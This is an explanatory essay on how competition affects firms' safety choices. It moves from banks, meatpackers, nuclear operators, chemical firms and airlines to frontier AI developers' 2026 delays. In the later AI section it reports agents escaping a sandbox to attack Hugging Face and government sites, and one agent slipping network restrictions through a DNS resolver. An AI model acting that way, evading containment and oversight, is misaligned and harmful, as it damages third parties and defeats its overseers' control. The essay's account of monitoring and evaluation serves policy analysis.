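| The business must repay | Its expected gain from the safer project | Its expected gain from the riskier project | It chooses |
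|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 23.75 | 22.40 | the safer project |
| 115 | 14.25 | 15.40 | the riskier project |

Now suppose the bank owes its insured depositors 102 and, as in Boyd and De Nicoló's model, all its loans succeed or fail together. If it charges 105, the bank keeps 3 when its borrowers succeed, an expected profit of 2.85. If it charges 115, it keeps 13, an expected profit of 9.10. A monopolist would charge 115, although this raises its chance of failing from 5% to 30%. Competition that pushed the charge down to 105 would lower both the bank's expected profit and its chance of failing.

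The model's result depends on that assumption about the loans. In *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) assume that some loans fail while others succeed. Interest from the good loans then helps cover losses on the bad ones, and competition reduces that protection by lowering interest rates. Competition may therefore make banks safer up to a point and riskier beyond it, or riskier throughout.

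Later evidence has tended to favour Keeley, at least for American banks. In *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017) relied on the fact that states opened their borders to out-of-state banks at different times, and that banks near a newly opened border faced more new competition than distant ones. They found that more competition reduced banks' profits and franchise values and materially increased their risk. This design is much better than comparing profitable and unprofitable banks, but the evidence comes from one country and from banks with government-insured deposits. Without that insurance, reckless banks would have had to pay savers more.

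### What do the studies say about market leaders?

The studies agree most about firms that are short of money, which usually have more accidents and injuries, particularly if they are small. This supports the claim that some firms can't afford safety, but it explains less about a leader like Boeing or DuPont, which could afford the safeguards it rejected. According to the mining study, the conditions that make a firm rich can also make safety more expensive.

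In statistical studies, more competition seems to improve safety when customers can recognize good quality, would suffer from bad quality, and can't choose something cheaper instead. Competitors are more likely to lower standards when customers benefit from leniency, as with emissions tests, or can't observe quality, as with heart-attack care in the 1990s. The effects are often modest, and the same reform can improve one medical treatment while worsening another.

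Few of the studies isolate the market leader. Bennett and colleagues separate new garages from established ones, and Rose, like McManus and Schaur, separates small firms from large ones. In all three studies, the larger or more established firms were less sensitive to pressure, but an established garage is hardly a market leader. The merged hospitals in Setzler's study come closer, and their care got worse after they gained market power.

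Becker and Milbourn provide the most direct evidence, because their study measured how the market leaders, Moody's and S&P, responded to a challenger. Both had plenty of money. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007, though much of the industry's growth came from rating complex mortgage products rather than the corporate bonds in the study. If the finding is right, both companies lowered their standards as they lost market share, and a lack of money can't explain why.

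## When have leaders backed rules that bind their rivals too?

If Moody's and S&P lowered their standards because Fitch was taking their customers, a rule holding all three agencies to the same standard would have removed that reason. In the decision rule, it would have cut D, the profit lost to less careful rivals, to zero. The same effect helps explain why DuPont accepted the Montreal Protocol after refusing to give up CFCs alone, and supporters of AI legislation often cite it.

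A leader can gain even more if the rule costs small firms more per unit. Suppose a rule requires every producer to run a laboratory that costs 50 a year. This adds 0.5 per unit for a leader that sells 100 units and 5 per unit for a small rival that sells 10. Some small firms close, and the price rises by 2. A small firm that survives earns 20 more from the same sales but loses 30 after paying for the laboratory. The leader earns 200 more from the same sales and gains 150 after paying for the laboratory, whether or not the laboratory makes anyone safer.

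Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) describes it as one of three explanations for early American food laws. Established producers of any size can use the tactic. In 1886 dairy farmers who were losing butter sales to margarine won a federal tax of 2 cents a pound on it, plus yearly fees of $600 for manufacturers, $480 for wholesalers and $48 for retailers. A shop that sold 10 pounds of margarine a week would have paid about 9 cents a pound in fees. Government chemists considered margarine safe, so the tax probably protected dairy farmers much more than it protected consumers.

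### Did the big meatpackers want the 1906 inspection law?

In the late nineteenth century three Chicago companies, Armour, Swift and Morris, came to dominate the city's meat trade by slaughtering animals on a huge scale and shipping the meat in refrigerated railcars. Between 1879 and 1881 Germany and other European countries banned American pork, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, a disease people catch from worms in undercooked meat. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882, according to *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024). Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, is openly sympathetic to the packers.

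The packers did not ask for inspection at first, partly because they feared it would suggest that their meat was unsafe. When Congress debated a federal bureau to control animal diseases in 1884, they led the organized opposition and dismissed livestock contagion as a "myth" (Olmstead and Rhode, 2019, *The Origins of Economic Regulation in the United States*). By 1889 exports had fallen to $59 million, and the packers had come to support inspection. An 1891 law provided taxpayer-funded inspection of exports and let packers request it for meat sold between states. Most countries lifted their bans, though Germany held out, and exports recovered to $114 million by 1900.

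Inspection also cost the packers money, because they bore the loss when an inspector condemned a diseased animal. Some secretly sold condemned meat to Americans until Congress introduced penalties in 1895. Small plants without inspectors avoided these losses.

In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel that described filthy conditions in Chicago's meat plants. Sales of meat sank, and Senator Albert Beveridge proposed a bill that would have made the packers pay for much stricter inspection. Thomas Wilson of Morris & Co. told a House committee that the packers would accept any number of inspectors "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that uninspected firms had "a tremendous advantage" because they lost no meat to condemnation. This second complaint was about D, and Congress largely removed its cause with the Meat Inspection Act of 1906. The Act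 made inspection compulsory for meat sold across state lines or exported, let the Department of Agriculture set sanitary standards, and funded inspection with taxes.

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1963 that the big packers had welcomed regulation because it mainly burdened their many small competitors. The law did burden small packers, because the department refused inspectors to plants it considered too small, which barred them from interstate trade, and others had to buy separate machinery for different products. Newman reports that the number of packers trading between states fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, while Armour's profits rose from 6% to over 9% of its net worth. Some of the packers that left interstate trade may have kept selling within their own states, where the federal law did not apply.

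Newman agrees that the law favoured the packers but rejects Kolko's account of how it came about, arguing that they were reacting to a hostile bill and changed it in their favour. Olmstead and Rhode go further. They find little evidence that the industry controlled the inspecting bureau before the Second World War, and argue that business leaders instead came to share the bureau's view when they saw how it helped trade. Their account may be somewhat generous to the regulators, since Lamoreaux and Coclanis (2019), in *Roundtable Review*, call Olmstead and Rhode's earlier book on the subject "unabashedly upbeat".

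Small firms also tried to use inspection against the leaders. Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, traces the 1891 law partly to local slaughterhouses and farmers who feared the Chicago companies. Butchers had lobbied state legislatures to require inspection of live animals, which would have kept out beef slaughtered in Chicago. The big packers therefore probably did not create the demand for the 1906 law, but they strongly influenced who would pay for it.

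### Why did nuclear operators inspect one another?

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident turned public opinion against nuclear plants across the country. That year the companies that ran the plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect them. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is named for the companies' situation, since one careless operator could ruin the careful ones.

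They also shared the financial risk. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires the other operators to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The blogger Devanney, a harsh critic of government nuclear regulation, argues that after Three Mile Island the companies belatedly realized they were insuring one another.

Suppose there are 50 operators, and each has a 0.2% chance of an accident each year. An accident costs the operator responsible 3,000 and each of the others 500. An operator's expected yearly loss is 6 from its own accidents and 49 from everyone else's. A programme that halves an operator's accident risk costs 10 a year.

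| What the operators do | One operator's yearly saving | Its cost | Its net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It joins the programme alone | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| All 50 join | 27.5 | 10 | 17.5 |
| The other 49 join and it does not | 24.5 | 0 | 24.5 |

Every firm would vote for a programme that bound all of them, yet each would gain 7 by quietly skipping its own share. Their shared fate therefore gives them a reason to want a common standard, but not enough reason to meet it unless the expected penalty for skipping is more than 7.

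Plants faced several kinds of penalties under INPO. It sent teams of experienced plant operators, who knew where problems were likely to be, to every plant in the country. It rated the plants and told chief executives how theirs compared with the others, which embarrassed those at the bottom. Membership was nominally voluntary, but Devanney writes that a plant would have found it nearly impossible to get insurance without joining.

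The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", backed INPO with its power to close plants. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a study mainly of the chemical industry, report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for how INPO worked. The NRC tightened its own inspections and safety requirements after the accident, as *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes, so the effects of the two reforms are hard to separate. INPO also keeps its ratings confidential, so outsiders can't check them against later performance.

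Nuclear operators had an easier problem than most firms because they hardly competed, so D was small even before INPO existed. Utilities mostly sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so a plant that shut down for repairs did not lose customers to a less careful utility.

### What happened in the chemical industry without sanctions?

Chemical companies faced a similar loss of public trust. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and industry polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required all of its roughly 180 members, which made most of the country's chemicals, to adopt it.

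Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, which together included more than 100 management practices. The codes listed practices but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so in theory a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the results to the association, with no outside check required. By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the weak enforcement, because it limits how far competitors may punish one another.

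King and Lenox tested whether the programme cut pollution, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity instead of comparing total pounds, because the list ranged from arsenic to food colouring. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and product type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that.

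The companies that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known, as one would expect of firms with a reputation to protect. (King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students which names they recognized.) DuPont was an obvious candidate because it would suffer much of any harm to the industry's reputation. But members also polluted more than similar companies that stayed out, perhaps because membership would make them look less negligent after an accident.

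Members then cleaned up no faster than non-members, and in King and Lenox's main models they were slower. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method estimates the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The study gives good reason to doubt that the programme helped, but is much weaker evidence that it did harm.

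Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members' reductions sped up after 1990, possibly because the programme drew critics' attention to them, while members' reductions did not. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credited the industry's general improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

### Why did airlines stop competing on safety?

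In 1997 American airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. According to *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, by the aviation professor Higgins, the group decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their safety data. Higgins recommends a similar body for AI.

The group combined flight recorder data with anonymous reports from pilots and other staff. Investigators once opened flight recorders only after a crash, but now the recorders supplied thousands of measurements from ordinary flights. Nobody could use the reports to punish the staff who filed them. Analysts could notice, for example, that planes were approaching a particular runway too fast, and warn airlines before one crashed. This information matters because airlines fly the same aircraft. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew survived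 the same MCAS failure, but their captain left the most useful detail out of his report.

An agreement not to compete on safety closely resembles what prosecutors accused American carmakers of and what a judge found cigarette companies had done. However, the cigarette companies agreed not to do research, while the airlines agreed to share it, with the regulator taking part. The airlines did give up the chance to advertise being safer than their rivals, but few passengers could have judged such a claim, so B was probably small.

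The safety team aimed to cut the risk of dying on an American airline by 80% in ten years, and reported an 83% reduction. Higgins puts the more recent risk at less than 1 in 98 million. Neither figure shows how much the data sharing contributed. Flying had been getting safer for decades, and aircraft, cockpit warnings and pilot training all improved in the same years. Fatal crashes are also so rare that a few chance events can change the trend. Every large American airline took part, so there is no comparison group like the one King and Lenox had.

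Shared data also help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that government records already contained more than 15,000 close passes between helicopters and airliners near that airport since October 2021.

### Does it matter if leaders write rules to suit themselves?

Leaders who support a common rule usually try to shape it, which is a strong reason to distrust them. The meatpackers got taxpayers to pay for inspection, and DuPont won long deadlines for phasing out its HCFCs. Consumers also had less choice because there were fewer small packers, and the industry estimated that the 1906 law added 3 to 5 cents to a pound of meat, about a quarter of the price. Packers had an interest in exaggerating that figure, but some increase is likely.

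A self-serving rule can still reduce harm. In 1906, government investigators visited 18 Chicago plants that used federal inspection and three that did not, according to *The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle* (Wade, 1991). They found mixed conditions in the inspected plants, but the other three were generally unsanitary throughout. Three plants is a tiny sample, and companies with clean plants may have been more willing to invite inspectors. Still, the advantage that Wilson complained about seems to have come partly from poor sanitation. Even Newman, who calls the law "cronyism", accepts that destroying diseased meat improved the supply, but thinks better refrigeration would eventually have made meat safer anyway.

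Firms that back a law also don't always get what they hoped for. Some producers supported the Pure Food and Drugs Act, signed the same day as the meat law, because they wanted to handicap their competitors. Law and Libecap found that these producers benefited less than they had expected because they could not fully control the agency or the courts that enforced the act. The meatpackers had run into the same problem in the 1890s, when an agriculture secretary condemned more of their animals than they thought reasonable.

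The leader's motive is therefore a poor guide to whether a rule is worth having. Better tests are whether the rule restricts the leader's own dangerous conduct and whether someone else enforces it. The margarine tax did not restrict dairy farmers, whereas the meat law put inspectors in Armour's plants and let them destroy the company's property.

### Inspection, penalties and a shared fate

| Arrangement | Who checked? | What could a careless firm lose? | What followed? |
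|---|---|---|---|
| Federal meat inspection from 1906 | Government inspectors | Condemned meat and the right to sell across state lines | Better meat, with fewer packers trading between states and probably higher prices |
| INPO from 1979 | Experienced operators, with the NRC behind them | Its standing, its insurance or, at worst, permission to run | Safer plants by Rees's account, alongside federal reforms |
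| Responsible Care, 1990 to 1996 | Nobody outside the company | Very little | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| Airline data sharing from 1997 | Airlines and government agencies together | Nothing for reporting a problem, though federal safety rules still applied | Far fewer deaths, from several causes |

All four industries had a scandal or an accident that hurt careful and careless firms alike, so shared harm cannot by itself explain why some arrangements worked better. But what firms had to protect differed by industry. Nuclear operators could protect themselves only by preventing another meltdown. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies were protecting a reputation, which a trade association can sometimes repair by changing what people think instead of how much its members pollute.

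The airlines seem to have managed without penalties only for work that depends on people admitting mistakes, because a pilot who expects punishment will not file a report. The Federal Aviation Administration could still fine or ground an airline that broke its rules, so the voluntary scheme did not need a way to handle a company that refused to be safe. No regulator enforced Responsible Care's codes.

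Responsible Care's later history is the most direct test of inspection, because the industry and the programme stayed the same while enforcement changed. After King and Lenox published their results, the association resisted at first, then brought in outside verification and a system for disciplining members. King reports in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that members are now more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste, and that the changes seem to have helped. The finding is tentative, and King had criticized the old programme for lacking these measures, but it fits the pattern across the four industries.

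## What have frontier AI developers done under competition so far?

Google was cautious about releasing chatbots until a rival released one. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In 2021 Google demonstrated a conversational system called LaMDA but did not release it as a public product. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. CNBC reported that at a staff meeting that December, Google's managers said a company of its size had more to lose than a start-up if a chatbot gave people false information. By then management had reportedly declared a "code red", and on 6 February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public in March.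 Bloomberg later reported that employees had warned against the launch, one of them calling Bard a "pathological liar". Google was about as rich in March 2023 as it had been in November, and the main change was in D, the profit it expected to lose to rivals by waiting.

Since then, the frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have written down what they would do under such pressure. In 2026 two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, also gave up time and sales.

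### Written promises and their exceptions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone attack computer networks. It sets capability thresholds and requires safeguards once a model crosses one. In April 2025 OpenAI added a competitor clause, which lets it relax a safeguard if a rival releases a model without one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

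The clause makes some sense for a single company, because withholding a dangerous capability from its customers protects few people if a careless rival already sells it. But OpenAI makes these judgements itself, and it is easy to be more protective than a very careless rival. Suppose five developers each have such a clause and protect their models at 80 out of 100, and a sixth releases a model protected at 20. All five could drop to 30 and still be more protective than the sixth. Each could argue that its own change added little risk, although together they would put the capability in many more hands.

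Google DeepMind took a similar position in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, writing that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what other developers did. Under Meta's framework from the same year, a model counted as too dangerous only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a danger that rivals' models already posed might not count.

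Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, committed in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. A footnote in later versions let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the unilateral commitment to pause.

Anthropic said it dropped the commitment because tests of dangerous capabilities had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, governments were not regulating, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. In place of the commitment, the company promised regular public reports on risk.

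According to Time, Anthropic still said it would delay development if it believed it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This company policy covers the case Bostrom describes, a frontrunner with slack. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is leading, and a company with rivals close behind can easily conclude that it isn't.

### What OpenAI gave up in 2026

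In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

The next delay followed an accident during OpenAI's testing of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. In July, thousands of agents broke out of their sandbox, a digital environment usually cut off from the internet, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, shut the agents down, and paused training for two weeks. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents, including cyberattacks that affected government websites in the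 United States and Australia.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for caution: early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards.

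The improved sandboxes failed after about a month. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could reach a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. In its technical report, which Kahn quotes, OpenAI blamed "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". The company again stopped training its most advanced models, and Micah Carroll, who leads its preparations for self-improving AI, said it had stopped running its most capable models altogether. OpenAI set no end date but said it would resume once it had verified the fix and tested the system for other weaknesses by attacking it.

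Three days after publishing that report, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it gave up perhaps a month or two of sales of an improved model.

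The two training pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI would pay for safety in advance. The harm was immediate and public, so in the decision rule the chance of being held to account (p) was high and the delay (t) was close to zero. Shelving GPT-6.1 is better evidence, because customers had not yet seen the fault. But OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time. Its agents had escaped again eight days earlier, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

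OpenAI also set out separate controls for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, because the July incident showed that isolation alone could not contain them. These measures cost less than stopping training, but they continue after it resumes.

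### Anthropic's restricted releases and its delayed training run

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its strongest model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Such a restriction reduces sales, but large models are expensive to run, so Anthropic might have limited access somewhat anyway. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the model's cyber risks in *Policy on the AI Exponential* while arguing that laws requiring only transparency were no longer enough.

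By September Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, since about that summer, AI had been drastically speeding up progress by helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, after the Hugging Face attack, Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents might be able to take over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei also argued that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, whereas current models provided plenty of evidence.

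On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and described what Anthropic itself had delayed. Press reports ran several decisions together, partly because Anthropic had taken them at about the same time:

- It moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January for its next generation of models. Amodei said this would give it time to improve alignment and make it harder for anyone to steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.
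- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported this decision.
- It limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

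The training delay did not affect models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. They came from the teams that build its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

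Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's training delay. If so, the delay differs from OpenAI's two pauses, which were responses to incidents. Anthropic had stopped promising to pause in February, nine months before the delay, but had kept the option to do so.

### How costly is a six-week delay?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. American developers are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of that.

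Faster progress makes the delay an even larger setback. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). At that speed, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as the company would have made in three months a year earlier.

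That calculation assumes that progress stops during the delay, which is unlikely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key paragraph on the online forum LessWrong, where one reader asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models. If so, it could spend the six weeks and the computing power on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader noticed that the delay ends around the time a new Congress takes office. A third replied that faking a pause would be a bad gamble after such a public announcement, because an employee would probably expose it.

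The staff transfers are harder to dismiss, since they have no end date and take people from the teams that give Anthropic its lead. But the timing may have made the delay less damaging to Anthropic's position than it looks. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the post, pointed out that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn, and thought Chinese developers were falling further behind. If both are true, D was unusually low in November, and Anthropic could pause with less fear that a competitor would overtake it.

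Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on the day the delay was announced. The rise suggests that shareholders thought any lost sales would be small. It doesn't prove that the delay cost nothing, because other news about the company was circulating, including rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

The delay was probably a real but modest sacrifice. Its size will be easier to judge in January, because Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Extending it while OpenAI and Google release stronger models would be much harder.

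### Should a worried company stay at the frontier?

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The organizers objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and cited its February decision to drop the commitment to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. On the day of the share sale, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, where Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety concerns, spoke.

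Amodei's defence is a strategy called the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and market pressure pushes other companies to copy it. His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which almost always become more interested in that practice. In the decision rule, this adds to B, the profit from visible safety, except that the people who notice the safety are potential employees instead of buyers.

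Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. Amodei thinks a full halt would be worse, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. Amodei also believes AI can be built safely, and wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

RogerDearnaley put the argument in numbers. Suppose AI goes well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds it quickly, but 60% of the time if anyone else in the race does. Leaving the race then looks like a mistake, but that depends on how the others behave after Anthropic leaves. If Anthropic and its rivals are equally likely to finish first, staying gives a 70% chance of a good outcome. Leaving gives 60%, unless the remaining companies slow down once they no longer have to compete with Anthropic. If slowing down raised their chance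 above 70%, leaving would be better. Nobody has measured any of these figures, and people who work at Anthropic have an obvious reason to believe that AI is much more likely to go well if Anthropic builds it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also criticizes the strategy, for a different reason, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He thinks that even the best practices Anthropic has adopted are "woefully inadequate". If so, encouraging rivals to copy those practices does little to make up for encouraging them to speed up. He adds that Anthropic could do much of the good from second place, which Amodei partly admits. He also finds cases in Anthropic's general record where the company did the right thing to its own disadvantage, and others where it didn't.

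OpenAI's case for continuing relies more on competition itself. In *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, which no company can achieve by competing harder.

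### Which rules do the companies want?

Much of Amodei's September plan was meant to remove the commercial disadvantage of slowing down for safety. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The one step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Limits on the pace of progress would need the cooperation of its rivals and the government, partly because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.

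The November essay outlines legislation that would require developers to assess risks during internal training as well as before release, submit to testing by government agencies or licensed organizations, and admit embedded evaluators. Amodei also described two ways government could control the pace of progress. It could limit the computing power companies use for AI research or, as Amodei prefers, stop them from training or deploying models beyond certain capabilities until their safeguards had improved. The second approach would give companies a reason to invest in safety, because better safeguards would let them proceed to more capable models.

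Anthropic also wants the law to require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. It said it would try this voluntarily, but for only 14 days. The difference is a rough measure of how much delay Anthropic is prepared to accept when its competitors don't have to wait.

Altman and Brockman proposed that the leading laboratories agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each new threshold. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That may be too harsh,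 since a threshold backed by real tests could stop a company. But a limit that the companies set and revise themselves has the same weakness as their written policies.

Both companies' records on legislation give some reason to compare their statements with the policies they support. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed a successor, SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has personally helped fund a political group that campaigns against candidates who favour strict AI rules.

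Companies also disagree with parts of the government over whether a federal law should override state laws. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants existing negligence liability to remain. Mowshowitz, who criticizes Amodei on much else, strongly agrees on both points. Amodei also supports three bills aimed at keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China. The bills would raise rivals' costs without limiting Anthropic, and Amodei justifies them on national security grounds.

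Anthropic may soon get a chance to act on its proposals. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have backed AI legislation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

### Is there a leader?

In 2023 OpenAI was clearly ahead, with the most popular chatbot and the best model. By late 2026, which developer leads depends on the measure. Mowshowitz treats Anthropic as at most tied for first, while one LessWrong commenter calls it the top AI company. Each developer also has unreleased models, so products on sale are a poor guide to who leads, and a company that holds back its best model looks weaker than it is.

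The leading developers are only a few months apart. This matters for Anthropic's policy, which makes a delay depend partly on whether Anthropic is leading, and for Bostrom's argument, which requires a frontrunner with a comfortable lead. With so small a gap, developers have little room to slow down, and each can plausibly claim to be the one under pressure. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays in 2026 while the race was close, so a short pause evidently doesn't require a long lead.

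### What can outsiders check?

Until 2026, outsiders mostly had to rely on AI companies' own accounts of their safety work. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. In its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic said it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. Johnson names SecureBio and Accenture as other embedded evaluators. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish than METR.

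In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication. The White House has encouraged similar steps across the industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence.

| Decision in 2026 | What the company gave up | For how long | What rivals did | Who could check |
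|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April | General sales of its strongest model | Months | OpenAI rated its own Astra model Critical for hacking by September | Selected users could test the model |
| OpenAI pauses training, July | Training of its most advanced models | Two weeks | Amodei called for a slowdown in September | Mainly OpenAI, though other companies had suffered the attacks |
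| OpenAI pauses again, September | Training and running its most capable models | Until it had verified a fix | Anthropic delayed its own next training run in November | OpenAI, while Transluce reported a further possible incident |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A release planned for October | A successor came out in November | Anthropic paused some releases that autumn | OpenAI, before its November agreements |
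| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | An earlier start on its next generation of models | At least six weeks | OpenAI proposed shared limits the day Anthropic announced the delay | METR, if its access covers training plans |

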